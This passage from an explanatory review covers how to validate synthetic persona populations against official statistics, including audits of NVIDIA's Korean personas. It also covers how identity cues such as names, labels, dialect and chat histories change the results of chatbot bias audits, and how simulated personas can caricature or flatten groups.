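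The total variation distance of 0.20 means that 20 of the 100 personas would have to move to a different cell to match the real population. It is also the largest error in the share of any group made up of these cells. Younger graduates and older non-graduates together have this maximum error of 20 percentage points, since they are 70% of the real population but 50% of the personas.

All four measures are zero when calculated for age alone or education alone. Jutras-Dubé and colleagues therefore calculated the standardised root mean squared error for one attribute at a time to test the margins, then for combinations of up to five to test the dependence between attributes.

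Total absolute error grows with the population, so it is hard to compare between studies. Dividing it by the population fixes that, but a low overall figure can still hide a large error in one area. The tutorial's example reweights a survey of 916 people to represent 1.6 million residents in and around Leeds and estimate how much cake they eat. Across the three attributes used as targets, the standardised absolute error is only 0.54%, and the correlation between the synthetic and official counts is 0.997. Yet in one ward near the city centre the error is 21.3%, and that ward accounts for 56% of all the error. Matching the ward's official counts required many people without cars, and only 178 people in the survey had none.

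The same name can also refer to different measures. The tutorial calculates total absolute error by adding up absolute differences. *Validation of Spatial Microsimulation Models* (Timmins and Edwards, 2016) uses the term for a sum of signed differences, so errors in opposite directions cancel. The paper simulated people aged 50 and over in England's 7,689 wards. For those aged 80 and over, the sum was only −251, although several wards had up to 15 people too many or too few.

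Standardised root mean squared error penalises a few large errors more than many small ones. Four errors of one person and a single error of four people have the same total absolute error, but the single error gives twice the root mean squared error. The measure also depends on the number of cells, so its values are comparable only between tables with the same layout. Adding 96 empty cells to the example would raise it from 0.40 to 2.0, while the total variation distance would stay at 0.20. Lim and colleagues point out that the standardised error also can't show whether a method generates impossible people or recovers real people missing from the sample, so they report precision and recall as well.

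Total variation distance is easy to interpret but insensitive to small groups. A group with 0.5% of the population could disappear from the synthetic population and add only 0.005 to the distance. If the evaluation is about that group, the evaluator should compare its synthetic and official shares directly, preferably as a ratio.

A Bland-Altman plot shows each error separately instead of adding the errors up. Medical researchers use it to compare two instruments, and Timmins and Edwards proposed it for microsimulation. Each cell or area is a point, with the synthetic count minus the real count on the vertical axis and the average of the two on the horizontal axis. If the counts agree perfectly, every point lies on the zero line. The modeller usually adds a line at the mean difference, which shows overall bias, and limits 1.96 standard deviations above and below it. About 95% of the points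 should fall within these limits if the differences are normally distributed.

In the simulation, the squared correlation rounded to 1 for every age group, so it could not distinguish groups that fit well from those that fit badly. The plots showed that the larger errors for the oldest group were all in smaller wards. But a plot gives no single number, so two readers may disagree about whether the fit is good enough. A plot is also no better than the table behind it, and a plot of margins, like a summary of margins, will not reveal a wrong association between attributes.

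### How NVIDIA generates Nemotron-Personas

In 2026, researchers in South Korea published two separate audits comparing NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas-Korea with Korean official statistics. The persona set is part of a collection that covered ten countries and regions and had 410,000 downloads by August 2026. NVIDIA uses the collection largely to train its own models, but *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), its paper on the software that generates the personas, also recommends them as "controlled test populations". One customer, APTO, used the Japanese personas to simulate elderly users attacking a model. After safety training, the attacks' success rate on 100 prompts fell from 6% to 0%.

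The Korean set has one million records of fictitious adults aged 19 to 99. Each record has seven short descriptions of the same person (at work, in the family, as a traveller and so on), so NVIDIA also advertises the set as seven million personas. The release post, Hugging Face's *How to Ground a Korean AI Agent in Real Demographics* (2026), calls every persona "demographically accurate".

*Designing Nemotron-Personas* (Meyer and Corneil) describes four stages of generation. The software first draws five personality scores, such as extraversion, each with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A statistical model then draws the demographic attributes. Next, a language model writes the person's cultural background, skills, ambitions and hobbies, and a further call to a language model turns everything into descriptions. Google's Gemma 4 wrote the text for the Korean set. Both audits examine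 the demographic attributes, which the statistical model determines before any language model is used.

NVIDIA uses a probabilistic graphical model for this stage rather than a language model. According to *NeMo Data Designer*, a version of the US set that used only a language model failed to reproduce even the age distribution. A probabilistic graphical model represents a joint distribution as a network where each attribute depends directly on only a few others. It might draw age and sex first, then education given both, then occupation given education and sex. This takes far less data than a full joint distribution, but each link left out of the network is an assumption of independence.

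NVIDIA discloses some of these assumptions. In the dataset card for *Nemotron-Personas-Korea-Extended*, a longer version of the Korean set, it attributes them to limited public data, the age of those data and the practical limits of the model. For example, the model assumes that sex, income, education and field of study each influence a persona's occupation independently, and it ignores interactions such as a combined effect of sex and field. For the Japanese personas, NVIDIA assumes that occupation is independent of education among people of the same sex in the same prefecture.

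The Korean assumption still allows women and men to have different jobs, and a model without interactions could match the official table of sex by occupation exactly. It would miss only patterns that involve three attributes, such as the same degree leading women and men into different jobs. The card alone doesn't show whether the personas match the simpler tables, so this has to be measured.

### Attribute pairs that the generator simplified

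Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, compared the strength of association between attributes in the personas and in official sources. The measure is Cramér's V, which is 0 if two attributes are independent and 1 if the association is as strong as it can be. In its basic form,

V = √(χ² / (n · (k − 1)))

where n is the number of people and k is the number of rows or columns in the table, whichever is smaller. To get χ², take each cell's difference from the count expected under independence, square it, divide by the expected count and add up the results. In the age-and-education example, χ² is 100/30 + 100/30 + 100/20 + 100/20, or 16.7, so V is 0.41. Bae used a version with a correction for the size of the table.

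Bae then divided V in the personas by V in the reference and flagged any ratio below 0.7. The threshold is a rule of thumb with no statistical derivation, and it catches only links that are too weak, not those that are too strong. The earlier persona set with an exaggerated link between youth and education has a V of 0.60 and a ratio of about 1.5, so it would pass even though it has only about half as many older graduates as it should.

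| Attributes | V in personas | V in reference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and occupation | 0.209 | 0.362 | 0.58 |
| Field of study and occupation | 0.080 | 0.236 | 0.34 |
| Sex, age and military service | 0.080 | 0.224 | 0.36 |
| Sex, age and labour-force participation | 0.420 | 0.386 | 1.09 |
| Sex, birth year and first name | 0.205 | 0.183 | 1.12 |
| Sex and marital status | 0.192 | 0.168 | 1.14 |

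There was no complete official table for military service or first names, so Bae constructed the reference from published rates and rules, which makes those two ratios rougher than the others.

To compare occupations, Bae first sorted the personas' 2,120 job titles into the nine major classes of Korea's standard classification. Text-matching rules classified 96% of the records. Bae also reviewed 757 titles by hand, which gave a second coding. The table below shows women's share of six of the classes under each coding and in the official labour-force figures for the second half of 2025.

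| Occupation | Personas, coded by rules | Personas, reviewed coding | Official figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant and machine operators | 29.3% | 29.2% | 9.7% |
| Craft workers | 24.9% | 28.6% | 11.1% |
| Managers | 39.5% | 38.5% | 18.8% |
| Professionals | 49.0% | 47.3% | 48.3% |
| Clerical workers | 40.9% | 42.0% | 52.8% |
| Elementary occupations | 42.7% | 44.4% | 51.4% |

The personas include far too many women in male-dominated jobs and too few in clerical and elementary jobs. Whether they pass the formal test depends on how job titles are coded. The ratio is 0.578 when the rules code the titles, which is a clear failure. It is 0.725 with the reviewed titles alone and 0.713 when the rules code the rest, and both pass. The review has weaknesses, since Bae did it alone and could see the automatic suggestions. But women are about 29% of machine operators under both codings, three times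 the official share, so the evidence that the personas flatten gender differences between occupations is much firmer than the pass or fail result.

Sex has some effect on jobs in the dataset. Women's share ranges from 25% to 59% across classes, but would be roughly the same in each if sex had no effect. Bae could not determine whether NVIDIA's design, its software's default settings or the language model weakened the association, because NVIDIA has not published the network behind the occupations.

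The personas match official statistics less well on field of study, and the coding of job titles does not seem to be the main reason. In a government survey of graduates, 83% of those with education degrees worked in professional occupations, compared with 40% of personas with those degrees. Among engineering graduates, 18% worked as plant and machine operators, compared with 4% of personas. Some difference is expected because the survey covered recent graduates in 2018, while the personas can be up to 99. But when the personas were restricted to university graduates aged 23 to 26, the engineering gap was still about 14 percentage points.

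The personas' rates of military service don match those of South Korea, where most young men do compulsory service. Bae estimates that 26% to 29% of men aged 19 to 22 are on active duty at any time, but only 1.1% of male personas aged 19 to 25 are. Even if nobody aged 23 to 25 served, the real figure for the wider age band would be around 15%. The share of male personas on active duty then rises with age to a peak of 1.7% at 31 to 35, long after most real conscripts have finished their service.

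Labour-force participation passes the test, but the personas are still wrong in ways that would matter to an evaluator. V measures the strength of an association but not its direction, so a table can pass even when the wrong groups are in the labour force. Among men under 30, 61% of personas are in the labour force, compared with 45% in the official figures. Among people aged 60 and over, the personas' rate is about 13 percentage points too low for both sexes. Unlike the official statistics, Bae counted job-seekers as outside the labour force, which lowers the personas' rates. That could explain part of the shortfall among older people but not the excess among young men, which would be even larger under the official definition.

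Bae chose first names and marital status as controls, expecting the personas to match, and they did. Names typical of older generations belong to 14% of personas born before 1950 but 0.25% of those born between 1990 and 2007, and no combination of sex and marital status is off by more than 2.9 points. These results show that the test does not fail every attribute. But NVIDIA drew the names from the same court records that Bae used as the reference, and the marital figures may share a source too. The controls are therefore close to what microsimulation researchers call internal validation, while the comparison with the graduate survey is external validation.

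The US personas have a similar problem with jobs. Women's share of construction labourers is 46.5 percentage points above the official figure, and Bae found substantial discrepancies in five of ten occupations. Bae found none in six groups in the French set, but the French job labels are so coarse that the test had little to detect. Bae also tested PersonaHub, an unrelated collection that makes no comparable claim about demographics, and got a ratio of 0.35 for sex and occupation. That figure is based on only the 1,591 records, out of a million tested, whose text revealed both attributes.

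### Close to which population, and when

Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, examined a part of the Korean dataset for which NVIDIA reports no simplifying assumption. They divided the million records into 204 cells by sex, six age groups and 17 provinces, and calculated the total variation distance from several official counts of adults.

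| Comparison | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| Sex, age and province treated as independent, against the April 2026 register | 0.0520 |
| Personas against the April 2026 register | 0.0181 |
| Personas against the 2024 census, including foreign residents | 0.0142 |
| Personas against the October 2024 register | 0.0083 |
| Personas against the January 2025 register | 0.0075 |
| Personas raked to the April 2026 register, against that register | 0.0073 |
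| Personas against the 2024 census, Korean nationals only | 0.0056 |
| A million random draws from the April 2026 register, against that register | 0.0051 |

The first and last rows provide a scale for the other distances. A set with perfect margins but no association between the three attributes would be 0.0520 away from the register. A perfect generator would still be about 0.0051 away, because a million random draws would not reproduce the population exactly. At 0.0181, the personas are clearly further from the current register than chance would explain, but the error is small. The share of any group made up of these cells is off by at most 1.81 percentage points, which is roughly the margin of error of a survey of 2,900 people.

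The personas match the 2024 census of Korean nationals about as closely as random draws from that census would. NVIDIA may have used that census or something similar, but Song and Hong claim only that it is the closest of the references they tried. The dataset card doesn't specify which tables NVIDIA used or their dates.

The register's date matters because Korea is ageing quickly. People aged 70 and over make up 15.2% of the personas. They also made up 15.2% of the registered adult population in January 2025, but 16.3% by April 2026, when NVIDIA released the dataset. The register changed by 0.0160 in those 15 months, more than twice the distance between the personas and the January 2025 figures. An evaluator who compared the personas only with the newest register would find too few old people, most of all in Seoul and the surrounding province, and might wrongly blame the generator.

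Official sources for the same year also disagree, because they count different people. The register lists Korean nationals at their registered address, even if they are studying or working abroad, and excludes foreigners. The census counts people where they usually live and includes about 1.9 million adult foreign residents, but it also has separate figures for nationals. In 2024, the census figures for all residents and for nationals were 0.0131 apart, over twice the distance between the personas and the closer set of figures.

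The right reference depends on the purpose. A simulated election poll should match the electorate, which in Korea means the register, while a test of a public health chatbot should probably include foreign residents. A test of a general chatbot should match its users, but neither source describes them. A distance is hard to interpret unless the report also gives the date and definition of the reference population.

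Raking makes the distance depend much less on the register's date. When Song and Hong raked the personas to the margins of the April 2026 register, the distance fell from 0.0181 to 0.0073. They repeated this for 19 monthly registers between 2023 and 2026. The distances ranged from 0.0075 to 0.0222 before raking and from 0.0067 to 0.0094 afterwards. The weights for April 2026 were all between 0.91 and 1.09, so raking barely reduced precision.

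Poststratification reduces the remaining distance to zero by definition, because it weights each cell by the official share divided by the persona share. This was possible with 204 cells because even the smallest had 246 records. Splitting age into single years produced 2,754 cells, 25 of them empty, and no weight can fill an empty cell. Even after raking, the distance with single years of age was 0.0219, slightly more than the 0.017 to 0.018 that random sampling would produce. Bae noticed the same weakness at high ages, where every province has too many men aged 99 and some have no men at certain ages between 90 and 97.

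Transport researchers have the same trouble with old data. Darsel, Côme and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility Of Synthetic Populations Over Time*, tested synthetic populations with eight attributes on data from later years and found that the match got worse with time. Raking to the later year's true margins for all eight attributes worked best, but forecasters don't have those margins, and the more realistic methods helped only a little. Someone evaluating a chatbot today can usually find recent official margins for age, sex and region, but may not find them for occupation or income.

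### Why the audits agree

The two audits agree where they overlap, and seem to conflict only because they measured different parts of the same dataset. Bae also found that the sex, age and province margins matched official figures closely. Education was less accurate, with bachelor's degree holders over-represented by 7.1 percentage points. Large errors appear in occupation and military service, where the generator either simplified the relationships or did not reproduce them.

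Bae's figures imply a total variation distance of between 0.09 and 0.10 for sex and occupation among employed personas, even assuming that every occupation class has the right total size. That is about five times the distance Song and Hong found for sex, age and province. It is also larger than the 0.0520 that would result from treating those three attributes as independent. The mix of ages and sexes varies only moderately between Korean provinces, so a generator can easily do well on that table. Occupation depends strongly on sex and education, so simplifying those relationships causes larger errors.

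Reweighting by sex, age and province does not correct the distribution of occupations, because it leaves the mix of jobs within each combination of the three unchanged. An evaluator who needs results by occupation has to include the joint distribution of occupation and sex among the weighting targets. Filtering can also make a population that matched official statistics diverge from them, and *NeMo Data Designer* warns that filtering may remove rare or dialect-specific cases.

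Which failures matter depends on the evaluation. A wrong mix of occupations may have little effect on a test of whether a model explains tax rules clearly to people of different ages. It would considerably distort a test of safety advice for factory workers, because women's share of machine operators would be three times the real figure.

### When a small distance limits the error

A small total variation distance guarantees a small error in an evaluation's overall result if, within each cell, the tested model's average score is the same with the personas as it would be with real people. The only remaining error is then the composition error, which has the limit given earlier. If a chatbot's failure rate varies from 10% to 30% between the 204 Korean cells, a distance of 0.0181 could shift the total by at most 0.0181 × 20, or 0.36 percentage points. Song and Hong state that the average scores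 must match, but they did not test whether they do, because their study contains no responses from personas or people.

The condition can fail because people in the same cell differ in attributes that the table leaves out. Suppose a chatbot gives bad advice to 30% of men on active military duty and 10% of other men. If 27% of real men aged 19 to 22 are on duty, the true failure rate for that group is 15.4%. If only 1% of the personas in that group are on duty, the simulated rate is 10.2%, even if the number of young men is right. Adding military service to the table would fix this case, but each new attribute makes the cells smaller. When Bae divided the million Korean records by sex, age band, province, education and occupation, 89,215 were in cells with fewer than five records.

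The condition can also fail when every attribute is right, because the simulator writes or reacts differently from the people it represents.

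## How a prompt signals who the user is

An attribute table may describe a persona as a Black woman aged 34, but the tested model receives only text. The evaluator has to choose text that conveys who she is, such as the name Keisha, a sentence stating her race, a question in African American English, or the record of an earlier chat. Each is an identity cue, meaning text that signals a user's group to the model. If the model replies differently to different cues for the same woman, two evaluators with identical persona tables can reach opposite conclusions about bias.

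### Names, labels, dialects and earlier conversations

The most common cue is an explicit label, such as a line stating that the user is a Black woman. The label can go in the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. A first name is another cue and can go in either place. Some chatbots also store names and insert them into later chats, so a name can reach the model without the user typing it again.

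Dialect changes the wording of the request, so "I have had tremors for a week" becomes "I been having tremors for a week", and evaluators can't remove the signal by deleting a separate line. Evaluators can also keep the request unchanged and put a conversation history before it. The history doesn't have to name the user's group, because its topics and writing style may signal it. Evaluators can take histories from real people who reported their age, gender and ethnicity, or have a language model write them in character.

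### Swapping names on the same prompt

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used names to test chatbot fairness. They took 1.1 million English prompts that ChatGPT Plus subscribers had sent in late 2023 and early January 2024, and generated replies to each one under names typical of two groups, such as women and men. They used only the first message of each chat, because a different first reply might have led the user to write a different second message.

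GPT-4o then compared the replies in pairs, without being shown which name had produced each reply. It judged whether giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would. In an earlier version of the comparison, GPT-4o was shown the names and marked nearly any difference as harmful.

Replies vary from run to run, so some pairs look stereotyped by chance. Suppose a model suggests an engineering project half the time and a teaching project the other half, whatever the name. In a quarter of the pairs, the man will get engineering and the woman teaching, and in another quarter the reverse will happen. The researchers therefore subtracted the second rate from the first, which gives zero in this example.

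On random prompts, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model. It was highest in open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% on writing stories, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. The quality of replies did not differ significantly. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.86 for gender but only 0.34 for Hispanic and White names, so the ethnic comparisons are less certain.

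The way the name reached the model also affected how often it stereotyped. Across 66 tasks, GPT-4o mini's stereotype rates were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from custom instructions, a profile users write themselves.

Because the prompt stays the same, a systematic difference between the replies must come from the name. But real groups also differ in what they ask and how they ask it. Let r(x, c) be the tested model's average score on prompt x with cue c. If group A sends prompts in the proportions P_A(x) with cue a, and group B in the proportions P_B(x) with cue b, then

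m(A) − m(B) = Σ P_A(x) · [r(x, a) − r(x, b)] + Σ [P_A(x) − P_B(x)] · r(x, b)

A name swap on group A's prompts measures only the first sum. A chatbot that ignores names might fail on 5% of simple questions and 25% of complicated ones. If 20% of group A's questions and 60% of group B's are complicated, the failure rates are 9% for group A and 17% for group B, but a name swap would find no gap. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect effects of writing style or choice of topic.

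The topic of a user's conversation can considerably affect the advice a model gives. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) prepended real conversations to 250 questions about salaries, benefits, medical care, law and politics. Where sociodemographic groups received significantly different salary recommendations, the most distinct groups were $342 apart on average. Individual conversations, however, could differ by up to $20,000, and their topic was generally the best predictor of the advice. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher recommended salaries and conversations about job searches to lower ones. Younger people discuss job searches more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower recommendations, an effect that changing the name on a prompt would not reveal.

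The conversations came from paid participants, and many had to start from a set opening question. Every conversation ended with the same 250 questions, so this test too leaves out differences in what the groups would have asked.

### Four cues on 14.8 million prompts

Evaluators who use a single cue assume that another cue for the same group would give much the same result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption with requests for health, salary and legal advice. It uses 14,440 variants of questions whose right answer does not depend on the user's race or gender, and adding the cues brings the total to 14.8 million prompts. Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 had to reply with yes, no or a dollar figure.

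The cues signalled Black or White and male or female users in the United States. The researchers took names from three published lists and histories from two collections of real conversations, and wrote 23 versions of the label. For dialect, GPT-5 nano translated the prompts into African American English. A native speaker checked all 546 phrases used to build the prompts and corrected two.

For each prompt and cue, the researchers subtracted the average reply without any cue from the average reply with that cue. This gave each cue a list of shifts, one per prompt. A high correlation between two lists means the two cues raise and lower the replies on the same prompts.

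| Comparison | Average correlation of shifts |
|---|---|
| Same race, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same race, histories from different collections | 0.92 |
| Same race, names and labels | 0.84 |
| Same race, histories and other cues | 0.70 |
| Same race, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Black and White users, same cue | 0.98 |
| Same race, different kinds of cue | 0.66 |

The three lists gave consistent results despite having few names in common, so it hardly seems to matter which distinctive names an evaluator picks. But results weren't consistent across different kinds of cue. Replies to a Black user and a White user with the same kind of cue were more alike than replies to two Black users with different kinds.

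The format probably explains part of this. Every name cue adds the same line about the user's name, and every history adds a whole conversation, whichever group the user belongs to. Each format therefore shifts the model's answers by nearly the same amount for both groups. The estimated bias is the small difference between those two shifts, so changing the cue can easily affect the answers more than the bias does. In a repeat test on 150 prompts per task, GPT-5.2 said yes to medical care between 72% and 92% of the time, depending on which cue the prompt had, if any, and its average recommended salary ranged from about $82,000 to $94,000.

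Tonneau and colleagues then treated each combination of a task and a model as a separate bias audit, nine in all. In eight of the nine, at least two cues gave results in opposite directions for race, with confidence intervals that did not overlap, and the same was true for gender. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, for example, Black users appeared to receive more favourable answers than White users with some cues, and less favourable answers with others. In 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender, a single cue would have contradicted the direction that most cues gave.

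The result that most cues agree on could also be wrong, since nobody compared the cues' results with replies to real Black and White users. Dialect disagreed with the majority in six of the nine audits and histories in five, while names rarely did, yet dialect and histories are closer to how people write. The reversals may also be small. Each name list produced about a million prompts per task, enough to make a tiny difference statistically significant, and many of the gaps for names and histories were close to zero.

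### Why the estimated bias can change sign

A cue can lead the model to treat the user as a member of a group, but it also changes the text in other ways. Suppose a model recommends a doctor 4 percentage points more often when it takes the user to be Black, and 3 points less often when the message is informal. A label that the model always recognises, and that leaves the style unchanged, gives a gap of +4 points. If the model recognises dialect 15% of the time and all the dialect messages seem informal, the gap is 0.15 × 4 − 3, or −2.4 points. Evaluators testing the same model would therefore report bias in opposite directions depending on whether they used labels or dialect.

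To see how strongly each cue signals race, Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race from the same prompts. The table shows how often each model guessed that the user was Black when the prompt contained a Black cue.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| Names, depending on the list | 4.7–11.2% | 0.0% | 8.6–35.6% |
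| Histories, depending on the collection | 0.1–1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

A model's guess about who a user is, made on request, is only indirect evidence of what affects its other replies. Still, OLMo 2 never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. It seems to have responded to the wording without identifying the group.

Cues also change how hard the text is to read. Dialect lowered the estimated reading level by about 0.7 of a US school grade, while histories raised it by 4.5 to 5.1 grades. Reading level significantly predicted the replies in all nine combinations of task and model. The dialect test has a further complication, because it compares prompts in dialect with ordinary prompts that have no cue, whereas the name test compares two groups of prompts that both have one.

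### Which cues resemble real use

An evaluator choosing among conflicting cues might prefer the one that real users give most often. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compares six cues partly on this basis. The cues are names and explicit labels, each placed in the system prompt or the user's message, and chat histories written by people or by a model. The paper rates each cue's external validity, the extent to which findings based on it hold outside the test. Human-written histories rate highest because every message after the first in a chat comes with some history. Chatbots can often get names from account data, while explicit labels are less likely to occur naturally.

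This ranking is based on reasoning about availability, not on a count of real chats. OpenAI's test does provide a count for names, which ChatGPT had access to in about 15% of chats in 2024.

Weeber and colleagues put 1,666 questions to seven models with personas that differed in age, gender or ethnicity. The questions covered advice, medical claims, moral disputes from Reddit and political writing. Replies under different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. These figures can't be compared directly with the 0.49 for dialect above, because they are correlations between the replies themselves, not between shifts from a reply without a cue. A question that nearly always gets a yes will get one under every cue, and this alone raises the correlation.

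The cues differed widely in how often they produced differences between groups. Across 24 combinations of task and attribute, names in the system prompt produced a significant difference in one, human-written histories in nine, and labels in the user's message in 20. In 12 of the 15 combinations where human-written histories produced no significant difference, at least one other cue did.

The table shows five of these group differences, in percentage points except for salary. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

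| Difference | Label in user's message | Human-written history | Model-written history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended salary, 55 and over minus 18–34 | +$7,849* | −$177 | +$276 |
| Advice to seek medical care, 55 and over minus 18–34 | +13.1* | +0.3 | −1.6* |
| Advice to seek medical care, Black minus White | +8.9* | +1.3* | −0.3 |
| Told they should receive benefits, Hispanic minus Asian | −0.3 | −1.5* | +1.9* |
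| Agreement with Reddit's verdict, Black minus White | −4.0* | +1.2* | −0.1 |

Human-written and model-written histories produced strongly correlated replies overall, but different gaps between groups. On the benefits questions, replies to Hispanic and Asian users differed significantly with both kinds of history, but in opposite directions. On the medical questions, human-written histories led to less advice to seek care for White users than for each of the other three ethnic groups, while model-written histories led to no significant ethnic difference.

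The difference in results between human-written and model-written conversation histories may not be due to who wrote them. The human-written histories came from PRISM, whose participants often had to discuss their values or something controversial, and the model-written ones came from an unrelated dataset. The study did not match the topics and used only five conversations of each kind per persona. Its tests also counted each reply as a separate observation, so one odd conversation could look like a difference between the groups.

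Model-written histories can also contain far more cues than real ones. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) had GPT-4o write short dialogues that had a cue in every user turn, such as a mention of a Kwanzaa celebration, and ended with a request for five films. Cues that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five tested models, while cues that the user was White did not significantly change any model's recommendations.

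Real conversations reveal much less about the user. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked the model Kimi K2.6 to guess seven attributes of PRISM's participants from their conversations. It did better than always guessing the most common group on only two of them, gender and English proficiency. A test with model-written histories may therefore measure how a model responds to a signal that few users send, especially if the generated text exaggerates the group's traits.

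### Checking cues with people

Before testing whether a model responds to a cue, an evaluator can check whether people recognise it. Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitBBQ*, wanted alternatives to names, which indicate little about age or wealth and often suggest several attributes at once. Some names also mean different things in different places. For example, Jean is a woman's name in English and a man's name in French.

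The researchers collected 140 candidate cues from ConceptNet, a database of everyday associations, and turned each into a sentence such as "Person A has a beard". They recruited 110 people, including 10 in India for the cues about caste, to write down which group each sentence suggested. They kept a cue if agreement reached 0.60 on Fleiss' kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. Sixty cues (43%) passed. None of the cues for race did, including blue eyes for White people, so the researchers dropped race from the benchmark.

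This check removes cues that few people besides the researchers associate with a group. But it shows only that people associate a trait with the group, which is also true of many stereotypes. An evaluator needs real messages to learn whether members of the group would mention the trait to a chatbot, and a guessing test like the one above to learn whether the tested model makes the same association.

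### The case for explicit labels

Labels give the evaluator the most control. Only a few words change between two prompts, so little else could explain a difference in the replies. Labels are also easy to produce, and they work for attributes that have no typical name or dialect. Histories from real people are scarce for some combinations of attributes. PRISM, for example, has no non-binary participants who are Black or aged 55 or over. In the guessing test, labels were the only cue that the models recognised most of the time. An evaluator who wants to know how a model responds when the prompt makes the user's group clear therefore has good reason to use a label.

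Most users don't say which group they belong to before asking about a salary. Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may treat an unprompted label as a request for a tailored answer. In their tests, labels in the user's message produced more than twice as many significant differences as human-written histories did, so labels may overstate the bias that ordinary users encounter.

Labels can also hide bias. ImplicitBBQ includes questions about two people where the text doesn't contain the answer and the correct response is to state that. In models with downloadable weights, bias on these questions was over six times higher with indirect cues than with labels. A model may have learned to avoid stereotypes when a prompt names a religion, yet still give a stereotyped answer about "a person who prays five times a day". These questions concern other people rather than the user, which may be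 why labels produced less bias here, not more. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the bias they measure with labels is an upper limit.

An explicit label can be a realistic cue for one attribute and an artificial one for another, even within the same test. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) combines real questions from an eating disorder forum with short user biographies that vary body mass index, vulnerability, gender and race. People asking about an eating disorder might well state their weight, so a biography that mentions it is fairly realistic, but they are less likely to mention their race.

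### What a test with several cues should report

Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting the result for each cue and the range across cues, rather than one pooled figure. If labels give a gap of +4 points and dialect gives −2.4, the average of +0.8 hides the fact that the two gaps run in opposite directions. The report should also include results without any cue, so readers can separate the effect of adding text from the difference between groups.

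Readers need the exact wording of each cue and its position, since moving a name from custom instructions to memory doubled a stereotype rate. They also need to know how many names and histories the evaluator used and where they came from. The evaluator should report how often the tested model infers the intended group from each cue, and how the cue changes length, reading level, tone and topic. If people checked the cues, the evaluator should also report who they were and how many cues they rejected.

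An evaluator also needs to know how often the target population gives each cue. Suppose dialect lowers a group's rate of good advice by 2.4 percentage points, but only a tenth of the group's messages contain it. If the other messages show no gap, the average effect on the group is 0.24 points, although the people who write in the dialect still experience the full 2.4. Without these frequencies, an evaluator can report each cue's effect but has no basis for combining them into one estimate for the group.

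## How generated personas exaggerate and flatten groups

An identity cue only identifies the user to the tested model. In most persona evaluations, a simulator also has to behave like that user, and it may imitate the speech of a retired nurse or a young conservative inaccurately, even if the attribute table has no errors.

### The case for silicon samples

The best-known case for trusting simulators comes from political science. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) argued that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had many political biases rather than one, and that a suitable description could bring out a particular group's bias. They defined algorithmic fidelity as how closely a model reproduces the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background found in real groups.

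Argyle and colleagues proposed four criteria for algorithmic fidelity. People should be unable to tell the generated answers from human ones. They should be able to infer the described person's main traits from the answers. The answers should follow naturally from the description in form, tone and content. The relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour should match those in human data. Argyle and colleagues set no numerical thresholds but asked for repeated support across groups, measures and sources of data.

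Silicon sampling gave GPT-3 a first-person backstory for each real participant in several US surveys. The backstories come from a representative sample, so the simulated population has the right composition. The results depend on whether the model answers as people with those backstories would, which is the behaviour half of the earlier formula.

In the first test, survey participants had each listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans, and GPT-3 did the same from the participants' backstories. Argyle and colleagues then had 2,873 people judge the lists. The judges thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's, and they rated 38.6% of the human lists and 39.9% of GPT-3's as extreme. In two further studies, demographics, attitudes and reported behaviour were related in much the same way in the simulated and human data. The researchers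 concluded that, for US politics, a silicon sample could help explore hypotheses before an expensive human study.

That is good evidence for a limited use. But an exaggerated simulation would easily pass the second criterion, since exaggeration makes a person's traits easier to infer. The word lists were a favourable test, because they collected opinions about other people, which are often stereotypes in the human data too. Only the fourth criterion would reliably detect a simulator that makes groups too distinct.

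### Caricature, flattening and misportrayal

Caricature makes a group recognisable by exaggerating the traits that distinguish it. Flattening means the simulated group varies less than the real one. Misportrayal means the simulated answers are closer to how outsiders describe the group than to how its members speak.

For example, 60% of a group and 50% of everyone else might favour a new law. A simulation in which 90% of the group favours it is a caricature. If the simulation gets the 60% right but every supporter gives the same reason, it has flattened the group. If outsiders attribute that reason to the group but members rarely give it, the simulation has also misportrayed them.

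An evaluator needs different data to detect each error. Comparing answers between groups reveals caricature, and measuring the spread of answers within one group reveals flattening. Detecting misportrayal requires both members' own answers and outsiders' imitations of the group.

### How CoMPosT measures caricature

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, measured caricature in open-ended text without using human answers. They had GPT-4 write 100 comments for each combination of persona and topic, such as a nonbinary person posting about health on an online forum. For comparison, they also generated a default-persona set, in which "a person" posts about health, and a default-topic set, in which a nonbinary person posts a comment and the prompt names no topic.

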